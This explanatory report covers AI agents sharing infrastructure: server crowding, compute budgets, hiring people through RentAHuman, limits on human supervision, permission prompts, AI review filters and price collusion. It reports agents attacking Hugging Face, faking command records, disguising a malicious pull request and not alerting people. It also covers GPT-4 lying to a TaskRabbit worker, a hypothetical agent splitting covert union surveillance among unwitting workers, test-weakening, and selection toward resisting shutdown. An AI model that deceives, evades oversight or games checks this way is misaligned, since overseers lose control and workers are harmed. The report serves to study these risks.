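Once the researchers showed the agents that a job had succeeded on A, the opposite problem appeared. Nine jobs were left for the last round, and the two servers could have finished eight of them. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A and finished six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9. An agent that joined the others on A had a two-thirds chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed on B. Spreading out was in the agents' own interests,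 so selfishness can't explain the loss.

The nine agents had received identical prompts and could not see each other's choices. If each had picked A at random with a probability of 74%, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. To give the agents a basis for choosing differently, the researchers added an unexplained number to each prompt. In one condition all nine agents got the same number, and in another each got a different one.

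| Jobs finished out of 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
| Same number for all nine | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Different numbers | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.00 |

The share of agents choosing A hardly changed between the last two conditions, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices. The trick had no effect on Haiku and almost none on Luna. An explicit rule sending agents with a low number to B and the rest to A raised Haiku to 7.46. Telling Haiku and Luna how many others were competing didn't solve the problem.

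Crowding does no harm when there is enough capacity. The loss disappeared when only six jobs were waiting or when the agents had an extra round. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) similarly found, with seven small models competing for a limited resource, that whether more sophisticated agents do better or worse as a group depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Its models are of the GPT-2 generation, with at most 410 million parameters, so on its own this result is weak evidence about current agents. Ezaki and colleagues used current models in their experiments and also found that capacity determines whether identical behaviour does harm.

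### Run budgets and the roles agents took

In these experiments, every agent in a group had the same resources, but in July, OpenAI gave its agents different run budgets. The agents treated each other's remaining budgets as useful information and mentioned them when asking for or offering help. PHASEONE[big], which became the main coordinator, introduced itself to its predecessor by pointing out how much budget it had left. An agent that organised much of the attack on Hugging Face also reasoned that its large budget allowed it to help others.

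For experiments that could end a run, PHASEONE[big]'s recruiters sought out agents that had few resources left. In one type, a volunteer tried to bring down its own target program to see whether the system would replace it with an easier one that the agents had prepared. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task. In one case, the volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

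An agent can't save its budget or transfer it to another agent, so anything left when the run ends is lost. The board let agents use the remainder on a question that others wanted answered. Suppose a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and its experiment would raise 300 other agents' chances by 0.1 percentage points each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain 0.3 in total. These figures are invented, but agents made the same kind of comparison in their reasoning.

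What an agent expected to achieve with its remaining budget seems to have mattered more than the budget itself. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run early, but others persuaded it to go ahead. Like many other volunteers, it thought its own prospects were probably close to zero already. Wijk and colleagues describe individual cases and don't compare budgets with roles across all 1,200 agents. Outsiders can't make that comparison because OpenAI withheld the budget figures.

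### Charging for compute

An operator can also charge for capacity. In the commons model, with a fee of 0.44 per unit, nine self-interested agents would use 5.6 units each, or 50 in total, and the server would produce the full gain of 25. But the agents would pay about 22 of that in fees and keep less than 3 together, compared with 9 when they overused the server without a fee. They gain from the fee only if the operator returns more than about 6 of the 22, for example in equal shares, so users have good reason to oppose charges even when the charges end the waste.

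To set a fixed fee, the operator has to know how much the capacity is worth to the agents. An auction can reveal this. If a server has eight places, the eight highest bidders can each get one and pay the ninth-highest bid. An agent that wants one place then has no reason to bid less than the place is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Agents can bid on every job, which would be too much trouble for a person.

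Auctions favour whoever has the most money. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) consider auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's account of fair division. An urgent job could still outbid a trivial one, but a rich user's trivial job would not automatically beat a poor user's urgent one. The scheme depends on identity binding, because the currency must go to each user rather than each agent. Otherwise, anyone could get more by starting more agents, and on Moltbook people had an average of 88 agents each.

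Selling places in a queue can also lead to new abuses. Huang and colleagues set up a competition for cheap processor time in which agents could pay a fee to guarantee their position. They report that two agents could move each other forward without explicit agreement while the others kept waiting. Among other things, they varied the fee, since a cheap guarantee is easier to use this way.

### Do agents that must earn their compute come to seek survival?

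Some developers want agents to pay for their own computing and stop when the money runs out. Conway's Automaton, software for building such agents, gives each agent a cryptocurrency wallet and is advertised as letting agents improve and copy themselves. Some writers fear a form of natural selection in which agents that are good at staying alive would remain and the others would vanish. Eventually, most agents would behave as if they wanted to survive, even if no one had designed them to.

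This kind of selection happens only if agents differ, their copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect whether agents stay in operation. If 1% of agents had a trait that led them to produce 10% more copies than the others in each generation, they would make up half the population after about 48 generations. This can happen without anyone intending it or any agent understanding it.

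The little available evidence suggests that the last condition doesn't yet hold. One independent writer traced the wallet of an Automaton agent through public blockchain records. The agent had received 45 payments of a tenth of a cent from 15 customers, earning about $0.035, and had paid about $156 for compute. (45 such payments would come to $0.045, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) It spent more than $4,000 for every dollar it earned. A single backer chose to cover nearly all of the cost, so the agent's sales had almost nothing to do with whether it kept running. This is one person's analysis of one wallet, though, and better or cheaper agents could cover their costs.

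Even if agents had to earn money to keep running, the market would reward the ones that earned more. An agent that sells useful work and shuts down when its owner asks may earn more than one that resists, because customers and owners would prefer it. Selection would favour resistance to shutdown only where nobody can easily switch an agent off or where agents pay for their own copies. The nearest experimental evidence on selection is the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where the danger was instead selfish use of a shared resource, which spread as successful assistants were copied. None of the strategies involved any aim of staying in operation.

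Some of the July agents gave up their runs, which is slight evidence against the idea that scarce compute makes agents try to hold on to them. One tried to postpone its experiment by two hours and wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away the remaining budget, but it apparently went through with the experiment. However, OpenAI had trained these agents to collaborate, and they had not been through market selection. They also cared about continuing to run only as a means of passing a task. Their behavior therefore doesn't show what many generations of selection for income would produce.

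### Depending on a few providers

Agents with separate owners and budgets may still depend on the same model company or cloud provider. Suppose each provider is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If 1,000 agents each used a different provider, and the failures were unrelated, on average one agent would be down at any moment. If all 1,000 used the same provider, they would all be down during the same nine hours. The average downtime per agent is the same in both cases, but in the second no other agent is available to take over the work during an outage.

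Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had a failure of this kind on 20 October 2025. According to Amazon, automated programs that maintained the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia conflicted and left the address record empty, so other systems couldn't find the database. The failure affected many businesses, including Perplexity, an AI search company. Amazon restored the record in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had built up a large backlog. Its tasks expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue, much as in the retry example. Engineers had to hold back incoming work and restart machines, and service didn't return to normal until the afternoon, local time.

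Many scaffolds can switch automatically to a second provider when the first fails, but this is safe only if the second has enough spare capacity. If two providers can each handle 100 units of work and each carries 60, the failure of one sends 120 to the other. Each can carry no more than 50 if the switch is to work, which means paying for capacity that is normally idle.

Using models from several providers also doesn't ensure that agents behave differently. In the final-round test by Ezaki and colleagues, the four models that crowded onto server A came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. A group that mixed all four would also have crowded onto it.

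## What happens when agents can hire people?

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks that need a body or a local presence, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched it at the start of February 2026. Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate. The site calls a task a "bounty", and one bounty can be open to up to 500 workers.

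### How a hire works

An agent's owner connects it to RentAHuman through an MCP server or an ordinary API. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes the hiring process. The agent searches the profiles, then either messages someone directly or posts a task and chooses among the applicants. RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow, so neither side can spend it during the work. The worker sends proof, typically a photo that records when or where it was taken. Once the agent accepts the proof, RentAHuman pays the worker and keeps a cut.

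RentAHuman's guide to its MCP software, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, shows that an agent can hire someone with little help from another person. The agent can open its own account with a name and an email address. Another person usually gets involved at payment, because hiring from a standard account produces a link to a card payment page. If the agent hires a particular person and then does nothing, the worker receives the money two days after the deadline. The agent can also dispute the work, which freezes the money until RentAHuman's staff decide.

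Business accounts pay only after confirming that the work is complete, so their workers have no escrow to rely on.

Every installation of the software has its own cryptographic key, and the guide claims this makes an agent's identity impossible to fake. Like the signatures in the July package store, the key doesn't reveal who is behind the agent. The software also lets one agent create several identities and switch between them.

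### What a programmatic channel proves

The only systematic measurement of the market comes from its first weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. People or programs had posted 204 of them through the website, 52 with an API key and 47 through MCP. The study calls the last two channels programmatic, and together they account for 99 tasks (32.7%).

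The site's server labels each task according to how the poster logged in, so the label is hard to fake. But it proves only that the request came through a route meant for software, not that a language model wrote the task, let alone decided to hire somebody without being asked. A person can write a short script that posts tasks with an API key, and a person using MCP may approve each step.

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for posts through the website. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some accounts reused the same wording, and a few told workers to send results to an address that only works on the poster's computer, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make. These patterns are good evidence that software made the posts, but a simple script would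 produce the same patterns as an agent.

The study's figure of 32.7% (99 of 303 tasks) is a lower bound on posts made by software, because a program can also operate the website. It could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many tasks came from agents acting on their own. Workers had even less information about who was posting. The site's field for poster type read "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 programmatic ones.

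### Six classes of abuse

Both researchers separately read every task and marked whether it was relevant to security. They report a κ (kappa) of 0.86. κ measures agreement between two people beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. But they also report 24 disagreements in 303 tasks, so κ can't exceed 0.84. If each of them marked about a sixth of the tasks as relevant, it would be about 0.72. That is still respectable, and they settled the disagreements by discussion.

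They sorted the abusive tasks into six classes:

| Class | Tasks | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 |
| Impersonation at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 |

The largest class is also the least clearly abusive. Seven of its 12 tasks asked workers to phone an organisation and report details such as its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar give a public library as the target. The researchers also counted a request to bring someone a cold drink at a set time in Barcelona as security-relevant. The tasks for fake accounts and for impersonating a software engineer in job interviews are much more clearly fraudulent. The study's examples of these two kinds of task both came through the website, so people probably posted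 them.

The six classes add up to 35 tasks, or 12% of the sample, but the study's test of screening includes 51 abusive tasks, or 17%, with no explanation for the difference. Both shares are lower than the roughly 30% that earlier researchers, cited by Mehta and Deshkumar, found on Freelancer.com, where people hire people. This kind of abuse therefore doesn't depend on agents, but an API lets one poster issue many such tasks quickly.

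### Screening the tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman was moderating tasks, so they wrote seven simple rules to show what moderation could do. Most look for certain wording, such as requests to create accounts, share passwords or move the conversation to an outside messaging service. One looks for tasks with many places and low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, 51 of which were on the researchers' list of abusive tasks and one of which was harmless.

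The rules would probably do worse on new tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the data and then tested them on the same 303 tasks, so they could fit the rules to the labels. They also didn't count obvious spam as false alarms. When the rules caught two borderline tasks, the researchers looked at them again and decided they were abusive. The rule on places and pay accounts for 34 of the 51 catches, and a poster could avoid it by splitting a large task into smaller ones. The researchers present the rules as a minimum and acknowledge that a careful poster could get around them.

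### Many workers, little work

Agents have to wait for server capacity, but on RentAHuman a long queue of people waits for work from agents. The site claimed 73,000 members two days after its launch, though Wilkins, in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, could see only 83 profiles. By then, a $40 errand in San Francisco had drawn 30 applications, but nobody had completed it. About a week later, Wilkins reported in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* that job-seekers were filling the task board with advertisements for their services. An early count in Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* gave more than 160,000 people, compared with 81 agents posting jobs.

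The site's claim of more than 11,000 tasks made the market look busier than it was. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page showed 12,049 bounties. They found 303 tasks, which had exactly 12,049 places in total. They suggest that the home page counted places over the site's whole history, but the exact match makes it more likely that it counted only those in current tasks. The site had 539,000 registered people, or about 1,800 for each task.

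Few of the places led to work. The study reports that 295 tasks (97.4%) were filled or partly filled, but its list of statuses shows at most 85. The 295 are probably filled places, which would be 2.4% of all places, though another table gives 0.8%. Even at the higher figure, there were at least a hundred applications for every place filled.

Becher reports that Tani claimed more than 5,500 completed jobs by March, when the site had about 590,000 workers. Even if every job went to a different worker, fewer than one in a hundred had done any. No outsider has confirmed the job count.

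Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, made the best-known attempt to earn money on RentAHuman. He offered his services for two days in February and, in the words of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), "didn't make a single cent". No agent contacted him even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour, so he applied for tasks himself. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Rogers also found that people were closely directing bots that were supposed to act alone.

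People did complete some tasks. In March someone offered $270 to anyone who would buy a live lobster and release it into the sea on film, and a diver did so. Futurism reports that the diver complained of not being paid, while the people running the agent said they had sent the money and blamed the site. The agent had not acted entirely by itself here either.

Sign-ups have since slowed. indy100's *AI is 'renting humans' for real world tasks it can't do itself* reported 655,400 in March, and RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Its home page doesn't show how many tasks have been completed or how much money has been paid. The start-up investor Y Combinator took the company into its spring 2026 programme, and Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists a team of three. The business seems to be moving towards work that companies commission, such as recording household chores to train robots,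 along with an experiment in which an AI manages a laundromat. The company deliberately left one kind of continuing data-collection programme out of its MCP software, so agents using the software can't post that work.

In the same profile, Liteplo claims that RentAHuman reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of its launch, but he doesn't say where the revenue came from. The site sells workers a verified account for $9.99 a month, and about 2,000 subscriptions would account for all of it, so workers may have been paying the site more than agents were.

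### What a worker can't see

Concern about AI systems hiring people began with a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, gave the model a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to run errands. The worker asked whether it was a robot. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse. It claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

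The test showed that GPT-4 could mislead a person to get help, but not that it could hire people independently. A researcher operated the website on its behalf, and the testers judged it ineffective at acquiring resources by itself. Today's agents can operate such a website themselves.

GPT-4 had to lie because the worker asked the right question. If an agent divides a job among several people, it may not have to lie to any of them. Suppose a company wants to find out which of its employees are organising a union, although the law forbids it to spy on them, and a manager gives the question to an agent. The agent hires three people at $10 each:

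- The first photographs the public notice board of a community hall, which shows that the union has booked a room for Tuesday.
- The second photographs the hall's car park on Tuesday evening.
- The third photographs the company's car park on Wednesday.

The agent compares the number plates and gives the manager a list. Each worker followed a true and harmless-looking instruction, and none of them knows about the other two. All three tasks would pass the seven screening rules, since each happens in one place and involves no account or outside contact. A reviewer who read one task in ten at random would have a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1³) of seeing all three, and would still have to notice the connection.

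RentAHuman could compare tasks posted from one account, but an agent could avoid this comparison by using several identities or marketplaces. Glama, a directory of MCP services, lists several competing marketplaces, including one that charges a 20% fee and one for errands in Russia.

If the manager had asked only why morale was low, and the agent had thought of the car parks itself, even the manager might not know why the workers were hired. The purpose would appear only in the agent's records, if its scaffold kept any. A third party could also plant an instruction in text the agent reads, as on Moltbook, to make it hire people for a purpose its principal never intended. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no case of this.

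They also found no case of a harmful job divided among unwitting workers. Their scenarios of this kind combine things they observed separately. Criminals have long used couriers who don't know what they carry, but an Iranian lawyer argues in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* that agents differ in scale, because an agent can write hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write one email. RentAHuman's figures partly support this, since the median task drew 29 applications and an agent would therefore have little trouble finding willing people. Getting them to deliver reliably may be harder, as the unfinished San Francisco errand suggests.

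### Where the workers stand

Agents that can hire people let a company check whether a shop in another city is open without sending an employee, and they let people with few other ways to earn sell an hour of their time. Tani told WIRED that people would love to have a bot as a boss because it doesn't yell or play office politics. But software can be an unpleasant boss in other ways, as Rogers's ten messages in a day show.

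The clearest risk to workers so far is that they won't get paid. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but never got a reply or any money. The poster got the follow before it owed anything. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no accepted worker, which Mehta and Deshkumar take as a sign that taking work without paying was widespread. Posters may also have closed tasks they no longer needed, and the data don't distinguish between the two. In the later version of the software that Pkg Stats documents, the same problem remains for some tasks that collect photos, videos or documents. Workers upload their files in place of an application, so the poster can have the material before deciding whether to accept it.

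The Iranian lawyer couldn't get that far because when he registered, RentAHuman told him that its tasks weren't available in his country. He points out that the people who most need work without borders often can't receive international payments.

It is also unclear who the worker's contract is with. An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe wages or be sued for them. The lawyer in JURIST names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The account holder is the most natural choice, but a worker may not be able to find out who that is when an agent can register with a name and an email address. A card payment can at least be traced to someone, but API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* reports that the site also accepts a digital currency, which may be harder to trace.

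Whoever the other party is, the worker may or may not count as an employee. Courts have disagreed about this for Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their fares and routes so tightly. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The lawyer thinks RentAHuman strengthens the workers' case, since an agent may specify a task in so much detail that it leaves no room for judgement. But its workers set their own rates and choose their tasks, which suggests they are self-employed. Any tight control would come from the poster, often for only an hour.

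Liability for harm is harder still. Criminal liability generally depends on what a person intended or knew, and civil liability on what they should have foreseen. In the union example, the three workers knew nothing, and the manager who asked for the names is clearly responsible. If he had asked only about morale, he could say that he neither wrote nor foresaw the instructions, and nobody else in the chain would have intended the result. Courts might still hold the company responsible for deploying an agent that could hire people without review, though the lawyer cites no ruling on this. The platform's responsibility for such tasks is part of a wider question about those who run shared services.

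If a task turns out to be unlawful, the worker may also lose the pay. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce agreements to do something illegal, though some protect a party who didn't know. On RentAHuman, if a dispute froze the money in escrow in time, the site's staff would decide who got it. Workers for business accounts would have no escrow to claim. Injured workers could also be left without compensation, since Financial Express found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site.

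## Can a few supervisors help thousands of agents?

An agent that needs a shop photographed can choose among hundreds of thousands of people on RentAHuman, but only its principal, or someone the principal has put in charge, can give it permission to delete a database. Agents also share the attention of these supervisors, who answer questions, approve risky actions, review finished work and receive warnings. Each request leaves them less time for the others.

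How many agents one supervisor can help depends on how often each agent asks for help. A reviewer who can handle 10 requests an hour can serve 9 agents that each ask once an hour, or 900 that each ask once in a hundred hours. In both cases 9 requests arrive per hour, and the average time from arrival to answer is one hour, by the queue formula 1/(capacity − arrivals). At 9.8 arrivals an hour, the average rises to five hours, and about 49 requests are open at any moment.

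### Reviewing the code that agents write

Software companies keep the best records of this load. Programmers submit each change to shared code as a "pull request", and a colleague usually reads it before it merges into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. By comparing developers with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests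 by about 1.5.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which meant about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
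| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests in total, barely more per reviewer than before. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and they approved most of the extra work without commenting.

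The share of changes that the company reverted (undid) did not rise. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Some of the unmerged changes may still have been open when the data ended. Neither measure shows that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because a lenient reviewer raises the merge rate and a revert happens only after someone notices a fault. The researchers claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so its reviewers may have had a harder time than most.

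Pull requests from people who run many agents at once get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. But this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so not all of them started skipping review because of agents. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those without AI, which suggests that the load on reviewers affects everyone's work.

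Studies disagree about whether agents' changes wait longer than people's. At He's company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than people's. These two comparisons don't allow for the difficulty of the change, and people may give agents the easier tasks. Changes merged without a human reading them also skip the wait for a reviewer.

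### How often agents need help

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often people intervened in the work of agents used by OpenAI's own researchers. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If interventions on different tasks are unrelated, a researcher who starts four such tasks has less than a 7% chance that none will need intervention.

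An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't show how long the interventions took or whether the agent had asked for them. It also leaves out tasks that failed because nobody stepped in. By mid-August the research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so even short interventions could add up.

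Agents also answer some questions that people used to answer. Researchers at OpenAI now post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance fell.

### Approval as a habit

Permission prompts are the most frequent kind of request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

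An experiment in the later article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts with a product of its own, and the result supported that decision.

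Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan covers many steps and describes them in terms of what the user wants, so users can form an opinion about it more easily. Asking people fewer but larger questions may therefore get better answers, although a plan can't show which commands the agent will later use.

Many users let agents act without asking permission. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had set a standing rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often.

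### When the answer comes too late

A supervisor who can't keep up may answer requests in batches. This saves time on switching between tasks, but if the supervisor checks the queue every four hours, agents wait an average of two hours before their requests are even seen. Large batches also make a single bad request easier to miss.

Standing rules and silent approvals remove the wait for a supervisor, but also the supervisor's check. He and colleagues found that their company sped up mainly by routing work around human review. Late in the study, the company began accepting some changes with only an AI review.

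An agent may also go ahead without an answer, as one did in July after giving others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step. If agents treated an hour's silence as consent, about 82% of the requests in the five-hour queue would go ahead before anyone read them. If they treated silence as refusal, they would get less work done because of the delay. Anthropic's automated check follows the second rule when Claude Code runs with nobody to ask, and it ends the run after repeated refusals.

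### Why no agent in July alerted a person

Supervisors can only answer agents that contact them. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents search all of the roughly 1,300 records for any agent that considered or tried alerting people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity. Between three and six of the ten hits were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

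An AI analyst identified the reasons. One agent noticed exposed login details but decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised a serious breach but saw no way to reach a person, and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Agents in this position didn't look for a way. Others treated the message board as the responsible authority. After seeing a private key in some logs, one agent asked the board for urgent containment, although another agent had presumably leaked the key.

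These reasons come from a handful of cases and explain only why agents that thought of alerting someone dropped the idea. More than 99% of the agents left no sign of considering it. Some may not have considered it because they knew of no one to tell, but the records can't show this. The AI agents that ran the search could also have missed passing thoughts. An actual alert would be easier to find, so the finding that nobody sent one is more reliable than the count of three to six.

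The agents had internet access, and one of them found email credentials in a server environment they had broken into. Using those credentials would have been a further breach, so OpenAI would have had to provide a permitted way to reach the outside world. A warning could have made a difference. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

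### Putting urgent requests first

Ranking requests by what is at stake speeds up the important ones without adding reviewers. Suppose one of the 9.8 requests that arrive each hour is urgent, and the reviewer drops everything else to deal with it. The average time for urgent requests falls from five hours to about seven minutes, while the average for the others rises only to about 5.6 hours.

The difficulty is deciding which requests are urgent. If agents label their own requests, an agent under pressure to finish has a reason to mark everything urgent. Sorting requests by type of work avoids this, and some software projects seem to do it already. Among projects that merge changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that nobody had reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructuring of code and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes by people,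 the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type.

Reading changes to tests least closely can let faulty code through, even though it looks sensible because a bad test doesn't break the product. Tests are supposed to catch mistakes in the rest of the code, and an agent could weaken one so that its faulty code passes.

### AI reviewers as a first filter

An AI reviewer can handle routine requests and leave the rest for people. The check in Claude Code has two steps. A fast model call gives a yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower call reasons about it and may allow it. In Anthropic's original tests, the fast step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the two together let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the fast step alone. With so few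 cases, the true figure for the full check could be from about 9% to 30%.

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate would overwhelm people if every alarm reached them. If 1,000 agents each took 100 harmless actions an hour that needed checking, there would be 400 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy forty reviewers handling ten an hour each. When Claude Code blocks an action, it instead gives the agent the reason and lets it look for another way. It involves the user only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

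In the experiment with paid testers, the AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Commands that got past the software tended to get past people too. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so tired people clicking through prompts are a poor backup for an AI check. More attentive reviewers could still help a good deal, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

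The filter can share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model. In July an agent sent Hugging Face a malicious pull request labelled as temporary network diagnostics. An AI analyst running on the same model as some of the attackers later summarised the episode for Wijk and colleagues, but didn't make clear that the request was malicious and deceptive. Anthropic tries to prevent this by showing its filter only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, the filter was worse at catching overreach when it saw more.

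Hiding the explanations doesn't help if both models misjudge the same action, or if the record of actions is false. Some July agents learned to run one command while their record showed another, although the steps they took to set this up were still visible.

AI review may also fail to shorten the queue for human reviewers. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), bot-written pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given moment than a comparison group it hadn't reviewed, though this may be because the bots' work was worse. Faster approvals can also move the bottleneck to code review. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, but these users chose the check themselves, so it may not have caused the whole increase.

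### A channel for warnings

A dedicated reporting channel, such as a tool that messages a named person on duty, would give agents the route that the July agents didn't see. Agents would also need an instruction that reporting is part of every task and won't count against them, since some would otherwise still conclude that it isn't their job. The instruction would have to say that agents can't settle such matters among themselves. Warnings should have their own queue, or they could wait for hours behind routine approvals.

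A reporting channel can become a bottleneck too. If 20,000 agents used it and 1% of them sent a mistaken warning, one person reading ten warnings an hour would need 20 hours to read all 200. Agents that share a false belief, as the July agents did about the judge, could send many warnings based on the same mistake. Software could group similar warnings, but a person should still read at least one from each group.

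The July incident can't show whether agents would use such a channel. A direct test would put the same agents in a shared workspace with planted signs of an intrusion, and give only some of them a reporting tool. The researchers would count both true and false reports. Some groups should contain agents already taking part in the intrusion, because in July many agents treated their peers' participation as a reason to join.

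A report also needs a recipient who understands it and has the authority to act. The 27 June alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue.

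## Does shared infrastructure make collusion easier?

The July agents colluded by posting messages in a package store, but agents can also collude with far less contact. Suppose two firms sell the same phone charger on an online marketplace, and each has an agent that sets its price. The marketplace could help the agents keep the price high in three ways:

- It can let them talk. One agent sends the other a message proposing that neither sell for less than $20.
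- It can let them watch each other. One agent raises its price to $20, the other sees this and does the same, and neither sends a message.
- It can give them the same adviser. Both agents ask the marketplace's pricing tool what to charge, and it recommends $20 to each.

Agents can collude explicitly by talking or tacitly by watching each other. Two agents with the same adviser may not be coordinating at all, because neither responds to the other, but buyers pay $20 in all three cases.

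### Why a price agreement holds

When two sellers both charge $20, each has a reason to drop to $19.99 and take all the buyers. Economists usually say that sellers hold back because a price cut would start a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that theories of collusion have used this explanation since Stigler in 1964 and Friedman in 1971.

In the standard model, the two sellers split a monopoly profit of, say, $100 a day when both charge the high price, so each earns $50. A seller that cheats earns almost the whole $100 every day until the other notices, and then a price war permanently leaves both with no profit. Each seller values a dollar tomorrow at δ dollars today, so at δ = 0.9 it is worth 90 cents.

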